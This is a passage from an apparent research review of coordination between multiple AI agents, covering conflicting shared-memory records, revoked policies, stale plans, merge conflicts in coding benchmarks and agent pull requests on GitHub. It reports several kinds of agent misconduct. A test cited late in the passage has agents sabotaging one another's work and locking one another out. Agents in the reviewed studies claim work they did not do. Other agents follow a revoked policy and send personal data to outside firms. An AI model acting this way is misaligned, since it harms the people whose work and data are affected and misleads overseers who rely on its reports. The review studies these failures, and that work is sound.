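In the LatticeMind researchers' example, one agent has read the official policy and records a new approval procedure. A second agent relies on an old note and records the previous procedure. A third proposes a software release on Tuesday, in a time slot that is already taken. Fixed rules detect the clash over the time slot, and they also detect circular dependencies. A model handles only the conflicts that those rules can't settle. It decides whether one claim should override the other, as with the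 two procedures, or whether both are reasonable plans that compete for the same resource. If the plans compete, LatticeMind keeps both and asks the agents to plan again. The researchers included this feature as a precaution and have not validated it.

For records about software, LatticeMind first ranks the kinds of evidence. Code changes rank highest, then settings and observations of running systems, and observations marked as outdated come last. A link to a specific code change adds to the score. If the evidence is equally strong, LatticeMind favors the newer claim, and a model chooses between the claims only if that doesn't settle the conflict. The rejected claim stays visible.

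The choice of rule can decide whether B deletes the orders table. Suppose a script compares the totals and records "copy incomplete". A then records "copy complete" as a plain note, based on an earlier look at the copy. A has more authority than the script.

| Rule | Current record | The other record |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | Complete | Overwritten |
| Source authority | Complete | Loses to A's record |
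| MemTX, if A began before the script's commit | Incomplete | Rejected as late |
| MemTX, if A began after it | Complete | Superseded |
| LatticeMind's ranking of evidence | Incomplete | Visible as contested |

Last-writer-wins is the worst rule here because it removes the warning. Ranking by authority treats A as equally reliable on everything, although a script that has compared the totals is a better source on this copy than A. A visible objection gives B enough reason not to delete the table yet, even when the wrong claim wins.

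The main evidence for LatticeMind comes from 75 questions in ConflictBank, a benchmark where sources disagree and the model must find the right answer. The researchers replaced names such as "authoritative source" with neutral letters so that no method could use the names to pick an answer.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 97% |
| One agent reading everything | 63% |
| Majority vote | 61% |
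| A model as judge | 60% |
| Debate between agents | 45% |
| Simple merging | 32% |

Removing the labels lowered the other methods' scores by 8 to 15 points and LatticeMind's by 2, which suggests that the other methods had relied on the labels. In a smaller test of 50 questions, LatticeMind scored 96%. It scored 84% without the rule-based checker and 82% without the model that settles the remaining conflicts. The drop to 84% could be due to chance.

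All these runs used one model, Qwen3-Max, and the five alternatives did not include last-writer-wins. The questions don't involve agents that act on an answer before someone corrects it. Results on planning tasks were mixed, and each benchmark had only 10 to 15 examples.

LatticeMind scored 0.83 on constructed software histories full of outdated notes, compared with 0.70 for a running summary. On histories based on real code changes, it scored 0.51, below the 0.61 for a one-pass summary. A further experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, suggests that the difficulty lies in extracting claims from notes. They trained a model to turn notes into structured claims, compare them and update the memory. On projects it had not seen, the model compared and updated perfectly but averaged only 0.30 at extracting the claims. No rule can resolve the contradiction between "orders copy complete" and "the sales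 export stopped at row 40,000" until the system recognizes that both notes describe the same copy.

### Withdrawn records that agents still read

If old claims are kept for later inspection, every reader has to tell them apart from current ones. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems distinguish the two. They stored a policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a newer policy that forbade it. Then they asked an agent an ordinary question and recorded which policy it followed.

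None of the systems protected agents in every case, and they failed in three ways. Some never recorded that the new policy had replaced the old one. Zep recorded this but didn't pass it on to the application. Graphiti recorded it and passed it on, but still returned the old policy in ordinary searches. Once the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default, mem0 did the same.

On Graphiti and on mem0 without its filter, agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), with rates from 15% to 60% across nine models. The rate fell to zero when the application filtered out revoked records before the agent read anything. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because agents received the text of both the outdated policy and the current one without dates or status and couldn't tell which was outdated.

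Neither waiting for a commit nor checking the source would have helped, because the old and new policies had both been committed and came from the same organization. Both systems ranked the old policy first in all nine scenarios. Shen and colleagues suggest this happened because old policies tend to have more absolute wording. They wrote the scenarios themselves, so the 43.1% doesn't estimate how often agents follow revoked policies in practice.

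Explicitly forbidding the harmful action in the agent's instructions seemed to make agents less likely to take it. They took it in 12.9% of trials where the instructions forbade it and in 81.0% of the others. But the two groups of trials used different scenarios, and models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions anyway.

### Three agents and one revoked policy

Teams often add a reviewer to catch such mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested this approach in 2,430 runs with three agents sharing a Graphiti store. An executor made a decision and usually recorded it in a journal in the store. A reviewer, who was not shown the decision directly, answered a separate question about what the policy required. A planner then answered a question about a related future request.

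| Condition, 810 runs each | Executor unsafe | Reviewer unsafe | Planner unsafe | Reviewer unsafe when the executor was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default retrieval | 43.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 96.3% |
| Default retrieval, no journal | 44.4% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 81.7% |
| Revoked records filtered from every read | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

With default retrieval, the reviewer disagreed with only 13 of the executor's 354 unsafe decisions, and it chose the unsafe action in 17 of the 456 runs where the executor had decided safely. Because the two agents made almost the same mistakes, the reviewer's confirmation was worth little. The journal strengthened their agreement but didn't create it, since each agent also retrieved the revoked policy with its own question.

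The experiment's design may explain part of the agreement. In the single-agent tests, most combinations of scenario and model gave the same result in all ten trials, so a second agent in the same scenario would often fail too. The filter worked for all three roles because the researchers applied it to every read. An application that filters only the executor's reads leaves the reviewer and planner exposed to unfiltered records.

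The filter also has to be in place before the first bad decision. In another experiment, an agent followed the revoked policy, its decision was stored, and later agents read the store with the filter on. When the researchers wrote the decision directly into the store as a current record, 71.6% of the next agents took the unsafe action, rising to 83.1% two steps later. When they passed it through Graphiti's normal processing, only 22 of 358 decisions remained as current records, and 7.5% of the next agents took the unsafe action. In 19 of those 22 cases, the next agent still took the unsafe action.

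A filter on the old policy can't remove a new record of a decision based on it. Removing that record requires a cascade like the one in MemTX, which would have to find a link between the decision and the policy.

A filter also depends on the memory system marking outdated records. When Shen and colleagues stored the policies as plain text and left each system to detect that one replaced the other, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other systems in none. They therefore built a guard that also looks for contradictions in the returned text and withholds the older statement. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. An early version used the order of search results to determine age. In one store without dates, it withheld the current policy, and the unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both statements and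 reports the conflict if it can't determine which is older.

### Current records and outdated plans

An agent can also go wrong even when its search returns only current records. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that stores a shipping plan based on version 3 of an order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. Nobody replaces the plan, so it is still the latest one. An executor retrieves the latest order and the latest plan, and ships the goods.

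To catch this, the executor has to compare three versions of the order:

- *F* is the version behind the plan, here 3.
- *C* is the version the executor holds, here 4.
- *H* is the version its owner holds now, also 4.

A freshness check tests whether C = H, which is true here. The plan is safe to follow only if F = H as well. Chen and colleagues built a check called PlanFence, which stores each plan with links to its inputs. Before an important action, it uses the links to get the current version of each input from its owner. If an input has changed, PlanFence refreshes it and has the agent replan once. If the versions still don't match, it blocks the action.

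The links matter because the executor never read version 3. *S-Bus*, which logs what each agent reads, detected none of 30 such changes when one agent made the plan and another carried it out. It detected all 30 when the researchers gave it the versions the plan was based on.

They also ran live workflows with five agents, in which a requirement changed after the planning stage.

| Method | Executor acted correctly | Task completed |
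|---|---|---|
| Refresh memory after the executor decides | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refresh memory before the executor decides | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| PlanFence | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The first method was bound to fail because the new requirement arrived after the decision. The second is a fairer test of correcting the record, and the executor usually adapted its action. But an auditor later in the workflow still used the old requirement and undid the correct action every time. PlanFence passed the refreshed inputs on to the auditor and completed all 30 tasks in the main comparison. A central store that kept the same links also completed all 30.

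The problem also arose when Chen and colleagues didn't fix the timing of the change. In 15 of 30 unprotected runs, the executor had the current requirement but followed an outdated plan and took the wrong action. In another 10, it corrected for the outdated plan on its own. The researchers defined this measure after looking at the runs, so they treat the figures as motivation.

In simulated use over mobile networks, PlanFence delayed each action by 0.14 to 0.24 seconds, less than the 0.6 seconds of a typical model call. Announcing every change to every agent was faster only when inputs changed about once per action or less. Frequent changes to relevant inputs can stop the work altogether. When replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 attempts if the relevant inputs changed twice a second, but none if only unrelated records changed at that rate.

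PlanFence relies on the application to record the links and declare which inputs matter, so it shares MemTX's weakness with undeclared sources. An input can also change between the check and the action. Matching versions don't guarantee a sensible plan. With unchanged inputs, 2 of 30 recorded decisions were wrong. The live tests used one model family and a single change per task.

### Did the correction reach anyone?

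Someone investigating a bad shipment may find the cancellation in the store and still not know whether the executor received it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, study what a log has to contain to answer such questions. In their example, a purchasing agent has to cancel an order by a deadline after learning that someone has revoked its approval. An investigator can't tell from a corrected approval record whether the agent received the news, or from a cancellation request whether the cancellation succeeded and whether anyone reversed it before the deadline.

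Researchers collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run had met its duty and the other had not. They then removed one type of evidence from each pair, such as proof that an agent had received a message or that an action depended on a particular record. In 328 pairs, or 82.4%, the remaining logs were identical, so no judge could have used them to tell which run had met its duty. Restoring the evidence made 321 of these pairs distinguishable. The researchers chose the pairs to test these types of evidence, so the 82.4% doesn't measure how often ordinary logs lack the evidence a judge would need.

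Their system, CAVERT, uses a model to reconstruct such links from a log, then applies fixed rules to judge the result. It can also block a proposed action and tell the agent which record to refresh. In AppWorld, with faults introduced by the researchers, agents completed 122 of 180 tasks with CAVERT's advice and 89 with simpler rules, with the same gate in both cases. On longer tasks, agents with CAVERT used 24.6% more tokens and took five seconds longer than an unprotected agent.

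Yu and colleagues also compared CAVERT with MemTX across four environments, and CAVERT scored 8.75 points higher on average. MemTX led in its own developers' tests but lost in this one, which a rival team ran, so there is good reason not to rank these systems yet.

Human reviewers found violations in 43 of 360 logs from existing collections. One of the collections contained only failed tasks, so this rate isn't typical. In 29 of the 43, an agent had relied on an unsupported assumption, as when it promised a delivery after a failed stock check. In 8, an agent had passed on a claim as better established than it was, for example by changing "unverified" to "verified". If A had written "copy complete, not yet checked" and another agent had repeated it as "copy complete and checked", B would have had no reason to wait.

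## Coding benchmarks: changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Coding benchmarks offer some of the clearest measurements of semantic conflict because a test can expose a contradiction in code in seconds, while contradictory notes in a memory store can go unnoticed for months. The benchmarks usually give two agents separate copies of a repository, merge the finished changes and run tests on the result.

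Git reports a *textual conflict* when both agents change the same lines. In a *behavioral conflict*, the changes merge cleanly but the combined program breaks, as in the earlier Django example.

### A merge that deletes the orders

Suppose a repository contains a function that compares the size of a table with the size of its copy:

```python
# copies.py
def check_copy(name):
    return row_count(name + "_copy") == row_count(name)
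```

Agent A has to make the result more informative. It replaces the true-or-false answer with a short report and updates every existing caller:

```python
# copies.py, after agent A's change
def check_copy(name):
    missing = row_count(name) - row_count(name + "_copy")
    return {"ok": missing == 0, "missing": missing}
```

Meanwhile, agent B adds a new file that frees up storage. B has seen only the old version of the function:

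```python
# cleanup.py, written by agent B
def free_storage(name):
    if check_copy(name):
        drop_table(name)
```

The agents changed different files, so Git merges their work without a conflict. But Python treats any non-empty dictionary as true, so if the copy lacks 40 rows, the function returns a report with "ok" set to false and the merged program still drops the table.

| Test | A's change alone | B's change alone | Merged |
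|---|---|---|---|
| A's test: the report gives 40 missing rows | Passes | Fails, no report yet | Passes |
| B's test: the table survives if the copy lacks rows | Fails, no cleanup function yet | Passes | Fails |

If A had renamed the function instead, B's code would have stopped with an error the first time it ran, which is much easier to notice.

As with write skew, catching this before the tests run would require a record of what B had read.

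### What an agent gains from seeing the finished change

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) measured how often this happens and how much waiting helps. In the simplest tasks, an agent writes wrappers around four helper functions that the researchers added to Django. A script stands in for the other agent and changes up to four of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of result they return.

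A "blind" agent works from the old code, while an "informed" agent starts after the change is complete and can see it. When the script renamed helpers or added arguments, the blind agent's code failed on every changed helper, and the informed agent's code never failed. When the script changed the type of result helpers returned, the informed agent averaged 0.13 failures per run. Waiting removed nearly all the failures. However, these tasks favor waiting, because a blind agent can hardly avoid calling the helpers the old way.

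A short message worked almost as well as seeing the code. When agents received about 130 tokens describing the change, the average number of failures fell from 2.50 to 0.04. Agents have less to read this way, but they may still have to wait, because the researchers generated the message from a finished change. They haven't tested messages that agents write while still working.

Xia and colleagues then applied the same three changes to 12 real Django helpers. One helper converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The script renamed it while GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that removes spaces and hyphens and then calls the helper. Across the 12 helpers, the merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs without information about the change and worked in 89 of 108 with a message about it.

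Most of the remaining failures seem to have been textual conflicts. When the script added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, and its edit conflicted with the script's. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93% worked. A textual conflict is still better than a silent failure because someone will notice it.

### Almost no failures in reviewed code

Xia and colleagues got a very different result with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers review before merging. They paired past Django pull requests that had changed at least one file in common. They kept 417 pairs in which both tasks could start from the same version and the developers' own changes merged cleanly. Agents then worked on the tasks without seeing each other's changes. Only one of 834 runs showed a failure caused by combining the agents' changes.

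Xia and colleagues think that developers had already made these changes compatible during review. The selection of pairs probably matters too, because about 36% of candidates in one batch were excluded for textual conflicts, and those may have been the pairs most likely to clash in other ways.

The scoring may also miss failures. By the paper's definition, a test counts only if it passes with each change alone and fails with both. In the example above, B's test fails with A's change alone because the cleanup function doesn't exist yet, so the test wouldn't count even though the merged program deletes the orders. Most tests of new features have this problem. The researchers adopted the rule because their earlier scoring counted bugs that one change already had on its own as merge failures. But if they applied the rule as written to the pull requests, they could detect little except damage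 to features that already existed.

They must have counted differently for the 12 helpers, because the agent's new function doesn't exist in the script's version either. So neither 97% nor one in 834 is a good estimate of how often agents' unreviewed changes clash in practice.

### Two agents do worse than one

In Xia and colleagues' tasks, the other agent was a script or worked in isolation. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets pairs of agents exchange messages while they work. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that can work together, but the researchers' separate solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks. Each agent implements one feature in its own copy of the code. For comparison, a single agent implements both.

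Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. The last column is calculated from the paper's raw counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The paper gives differing figures for this drop in success. The abstract gives an average of 30% across models, the introduction gives around 50% for the two leading models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an appendix gives 41% for all models after grouping tasks by difficulty. The raw counts show a relative drop of 44% for the two leading models together and 46% for all five models. "Around 50%" is a generous rounding, and the 30% doesn't obviously follow from the counts. Success drops by about 20 percentage points for each of the leading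 models.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable because more features have to work, but if each feature had the same independent chance of success as with two agents, the rates would have been about 57% with three and 47% with four.

### Messages that prevent only textual conflicts

Messages made agents less likely to edit the same lines, but they didn't make the final program more likely to work. The table shows GPT-5's success rate.

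| How the changes were combined | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Git merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Git merge, then automatic conflict resolution | 27.9% | 27.9% |

So the messages achieved roughly what a simple merge tool could do afterwards. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told agents to agree on line ranges and avoid overlapping edits, with much less emphasis on agreeing how the combined code should behave.

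In one case, two agents were changing how a program loads images. They agreed that the program should rotate an image according to its metadata before cropping it. Both expected no conflict, and the text merged cleanly, but the rotation code was missing from the result. The test received an image with its width and height swapped.

A message about unfinished work is itself an unconfirmed record. In another run, an agent reported that it had added two parameters to a function and gave the line number, but the merged code contained only one of them. Its partner couldn't have checked the report, because each agent saw only its own copy of the code.

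Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. In 42%, an agent had clearly announced its work but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent hadn't done what it promised, and in 26%, communication broke down, for example when a question went unanswered. They suggest that agents paste the exact function signature they have agreed on and check that the code fits together before reporting that it is safe. That would let the partner check at least part of a claim before relying on it.

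### Taking turns compared with working in parallel

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and let one agent wait for the other. Each of their 155 tasks has two requirements, written as if by developers who hadn't spoken to each other.

In the 70 *complementary* tasks, the agents have to agree on an interface. Their code fails if, for example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the 85 *contradictory* tasks, both agents need to change the same code in ways that don't combine automatically, although a joint solution exists. In one of these, both agents change a function that checks whether a variable name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. One agent has to replace the rules for valid names, and the other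 has to add an option for names that contain dots.

The table shows how often the combined code met both requirements. The Claude Opus 4.8 results cover 85 of the 155 tasks. The open-weight results cover all 155 and are averages across six combinations of models and agent software.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
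|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |

On contradictory tasks, waiting for the other agent to finish raised Opus 4.8's success rate from 16% to 54% and barely changed the number of tokens used. Opus 4.8's gain on complementary tasks could be due to chance, but all six open-weight combinations improved on both kinds of task.

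The main drawback of waiting is the delay, which Mediratta and colleagues don't report. If both tasks take 30 minutes, the second agent finishes 30 minutes later than it would have working in parallel. Waiting prevents a failure in about 38% of contradictory tasks, so by the basic rule it is worthwhile if repairing a failed merge takes more than about 79 minutes.

However, the researchers selected tasks that clash. If only one pair of tasks in a hundred clashed like this and the rest merged without trouble, a repair would have to take more than 130 hours to justify making the second agent in every pair wait. It therefore makes more sense for an agent to wait only when there is some sign that two tasks affect the same code.

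Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns is impractical with hundreds of agents. That is true if every agent has to wait for every other, but an agent only needs to wait for changes that affect its own work. Those changes are hard to identify before anyone has written them.

### Merge tools and overwritten work

Even when each parallel agent could run the hidden tests for its own requirement, Opus 4.8 solved only 38% of the contradictory tasks. A single agent with both requirements and all the tests solved 98%.

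Better merging didn't close the gap either. The parallel results above already count a task as solved if any of three methods works: applying both sets of edits, using Git, or having a model resolve the conflicts. On contradictory tasks, unaware open-weight agents had built two incompatible designs before the merge, and having a model resolve the conflicts raised their success rate from 9% with Git to 19%.

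Agents also failed differently on the two kinds of task. In 58% of Opus 4.8's failures on contradictory tasks when agents worked in parallel, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Nearly all of these cases produced a textual conflict, which Git would have reported. In 53% of failures on complementary tasks, the code merged cleanly and then broke because the agents had chosen different names, arguments or data formats. Complementary tasks may therefore be more dangerous for a team that merges automatically, even though agents solve more of them.

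Waiting also has a risk, because the second agent can undo the first agent's work. In 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. Sequential runs met the first requirement 37% of the time when this happened and 73% of the time when it didn't.

Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs with such overwriting from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Telling the second agent which requirement the earlier edits serve would probably help. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost by more than half on contradictory tasks without improving the results.

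### Why messages helped so little

Opus 4.8 agents usually wrote to each other about the right part of the code. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 74% on complementary ones. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit.

Late reading can't be the whole explanation, because in *CooperBench* incoming messages appeared automatically in an agent's next prompt and success still didn't improve. Xia and colleagues' messages worked much better, probably because they accurately described a finished change and arrived before the agent had written anything that depended on the old code.

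Messages also seem better suited to agreeing on an interface than to reworking the same code. In the best arrangement, where each agent had an inbox and agreed checkpoints, Opus 4.8 solved 77% of complementary tasks, as many as when one agent waited for the other, but it used more tokens. On contradictory tasks, it solved 32% with this arrangement and 54% when one agent waited.

When each agent also received the other's requirement, Opus 4.8 solved 56% of contradictory tasks, using 2.74 times as many tokens as a single agent. In 85% of these conversations, the agents chose an owner for the disputed code, much like negotiating their own lock. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. This difference may overstate the benefit of ownership, since agents might find it easier to choose an owner on easier tasks.

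Some agents avoid merge conflicts by working in separate files. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged few of their pull requests, often abandoning them after conflicts. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work. Separate files prevent textual conflicts, but the merged program can still fail. A and B also worked in separate files, and their merged program deleted the orders.

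### Edits made while an agent is working

The code can also change while an agent is working on it. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who edits the code just as the agent reaches the relevant part. The edits are short and plausible but wrong, and each comes with a message from the simulated user. Adding the correct solution on top of an edit doesn't make the tests pass, so the agent has to notice the conflict and resolve it.

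On 200 tasks, the edits lowered the success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points on average.

| Model | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The two strongest models did only slightly worse with the edits, but among the others, how well a model worked alone poorly predicted how well it did with them. MiniMax M2.7, for example, ranked third without the edits and eighth with them.

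In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end, even though the agents had received a message about the edit. According to a summary of *SWE-Touch* on Hugging Face, further tests traced the drop to the edit, not the message.

Waiting wouldn't have helped these agents, because the edit was already in the code and nobody was going to withdraw it. The agents needed to compare the edit with the task and test the affected behavior. They may also have trusted the edit because it came from a user, so they might be more suspicious of another agent's edit.

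Too much suspicion would also be harmful, since colleagues presumably make most edits for good reason. *SWE-Shift* (2026) therefore tests whether agents can preserve another party's valid change and whether they account for irreversible effects.

### Instructions that cannot all be carried out

In the benchmarks that pair two agents, some version of the code satisfies both agents' instructions. Anthropic tested a case where no such version exists. Three copies of the same model worked on one server program, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

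With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. Anthropic designed the scenario to produce a conflict, so these figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work.

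No rule about waiting can resolve this kind of conflict. If the agents take turns, the program ends up in whichever language the last agent prefers. Locking only delays the next rewrite, and a serializable database would accept any of the three results.

The choice of language belongs to the people who gave the instructions. In many of the truces, the agents recognized that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in.

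## Observations of agents in real use

Researchers chose or built the benchmark tasks above, often because the tasks clash. GitHub's public history of pull requests shows more ordinary work, and anyone can replay the merges. Three recent studies did this with pull requests by coding agents. All three use data from AIDev, a public collection of such pull requests, so their results aren't independent.

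### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository. A pull request can stay open for days while it waits for review, so the agents were not necessarily working at the same moment. Ten of the repositories supplied 91.4% of the overlapping pairs.

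The researchers measured conflicts by taking one overlapping pair of pull requests per repository and having Git merge the two branches. They did this separately for pairs from the same product, such as two by OpenAI's Codex, and for pairs from different products.

Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) then built a larger set of pairs from about 1,100 repositories, described in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. One part covers pull requests that changed the same source file and that the projects eventually accepted.

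*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used a January 2026 copy of AIDev to test whether individual pull requests still merged with their target branches.

In all three studies, a conflict means that Git could not combine the text automatically.

| Study | What the researchers merged | Number tested | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests, same product | 601 | 19.8% |
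| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests, different products | 115 | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Two accepted pull requests that changed the same source file | 5,936 | 21.1% |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | One unmerged pull request and its target branch | 107,026 | 27.7% |

The gap between the first two rows is only weak evidence that agents from different companies get in each other's way. Subramanian and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories and found conflicts in 28.3% and 43.3% of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairs from different products are also rare, at 0.5% of all overlapping pairs.

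The last row needs more care. Ogenrwot and Businge had to leave out every merged pull request, because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that someone resolved before merging. Their candidates were therefore only about 15% of the 932,791 pull requests in the collection, and probably the ones most likely to conflict. If none of the others had conflicted, the overall rate would be about 4%. The true rate is presumably higher, but nobody can recover it from the merged code.

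A merge conflict may also result from neglect. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier work in which merge conflicts accounted for just over 1% of rejected agent pull requests. Many of the conflicts they counted may have appeared while an unwanted pull request stayed open and the project's code changed.

Larger changes conflicted more often. About 10% of pull requests that changed around two lines had conflicts, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed around 25. The rate levelled off at 32% to 33% for larger changes. So splitting work into smaller pieces lowers the conflict rate only if the pieces are very small.

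### Conflicts with an outdated branch

Two pull requests can conflict even if they change different files. Suppose agent A starts from the current main branch and edits `copies.py`. A colleague then changes the same lines on the main branch. Agent B starts from the updated main branch and edits only `report.py`. If someone merges A's branch with B's, Git reports a conflict in `copies.py`, because B's branch contains the colleague's change.

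Subramanian and colleagues found that 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%) in the earlier sample involved pull requests with no changed file in common. In 64 of these, every conflicting file had been changed by only one of the two pull requests. The researchers also tried to rebuild both sets of edits on the same starting version, and the 48 pairs they managed to rebuild all merged cleanly.

This changes how we should read the rates in the first two rows of the table. Only 88 of the 715 pairs with complete data, about 12%, both conflicted and shared a changed file. Many of the other conflicts look like stale reads of the main branch, which A could have avoided by updating its copy before submitting. Subramanian and colleagues can't tell how many, because they don't have the state of the main branch at the time.

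A list of changed files is a poor basis for deciding which agents should wait. When researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the names of the changed files, it caught 92% of the conflicts where the files overlapped but only 2 of the 79 where they didn't.

### What a clean merge can hide

Xu and colleagues place *build* conflicts between textual and semantic conflicts. In a build conflict, the text merges but the combined program won't compile.

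None of the researchers compiled or ran the merged programs, so the rates above leave out build and semantic conflicts. The merge that deleted the orders table would count as clean. The coding benchmarks show that many failures are of this kind.

Agents can also do the same job twice without Git detecting it. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of these pairs had no changed file in common. Some probably contain two separate solutions to one problem, and Git would merge both without reporting a conflict.

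Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound on conflict between pull requests. That is right if every textual conflict counts, but some are trivial. In a pilot with 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the projects' final code. In 76.2% of the passages, the final text matched one of three mechanical choices: keep the earlier version, keep the later one, or keep both. So a conflict rate of 20% doesn't show that agents had contradictory intentions in a fifth of cases, because it includes harmless clashes and misses the silent failures. We don't know which of these errors is larger.

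### Human-written code for comparison

None of the three studies measured human pull requests in the same repositories. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an older study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. That figure is not directly comparable to their own 27.7%, because it covers merges that people completed in one language, while theirs covers unmerged pull requests in many languages. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human pull requests from the same projects, which would allow a fair comparison.

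People are not reliable at coordination either. *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* (2022), by Tang and colleagues, examined 91 places in eight popular web applications where programmers had written their own locks or checks instead of relying on the database. It found concurrency bugs in 53 of them, with severe consequences in 28. The developers could test and revise these applications for years.

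That figure describes the coordination code, so it doesn't measure how often two people's work collides. The closest equivalents for agents are the faults Khan found in LangGraph and deer-flow, but Khan was looking for particular faults, so there is no rate to compare with 53 in 91. Both sets of findings suggest that a team that writes its own locking for agents will probably get some of it wrong, and that an existing database is safer where it fits.

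### What it would cost to take turns

Subramanian and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if agents had waited. They replayed the history of 97 repositories, with 19,397 pull requests, and used a scheduler to either start each pull request immediately or delay it. The delays were meant to keep pull requests that would change the same files from overlapping in time.

| Rule | Overlaps removed (median) | Added time until all work was done (median) |
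|---|---|---|
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167.3% |
| Delay only likely overlaps, using a trained predictor | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| Delay only actual overlaps, with perfect foresight | 100% | 33.4% |

Strict turn-taking would add almost 17 days to a batch of work that would otherwise take ten, and the predictor would add six and a half. Roughly half of the predictor's delay comes from poor guesses and would disappear with perfect foresight.

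Overlap between two pull requests is hard to predict before the code exists. A language model given only the titles and descriptions ranked an overlapping pair above a non-overlapping one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the timing and other details raised this to 74%.

These delays are probably overestimates for agents that wait only for each other, because the simulation appears to count the whole time a pull request stayed open, including time spent waiting for a human reviewer. The benefits are also uncertain, since the scheduler prevents shared files and almost half of the textual conflicts involved no shared files.

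A trial merge is a much faster way to check for textual conflicts, taking a median of 0.02 seconds on the researchers' machine. At that speed, Git could check all 4,950 pairs among 100 open pull requests in under two minutes. Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair wherever trial merges are this fast. The check comes after the agents have done the work, so some of that work may still be wasted.

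Compiling and testing each merged pair takes far longer, so it makes sense to check the riskiest pairs first. A model that used the history of both branches found 82.9% of the textual conflicts by checking a third of the pairs. Whether the same signals would help find semantic conflicts is unknown.

### Why multi-agent runs fail

Pull requests show only what agents submitted. Researchers need complete records of the agents' steps to see how an error passes from one agent to another, but most public records of this kind come from benchmarks.

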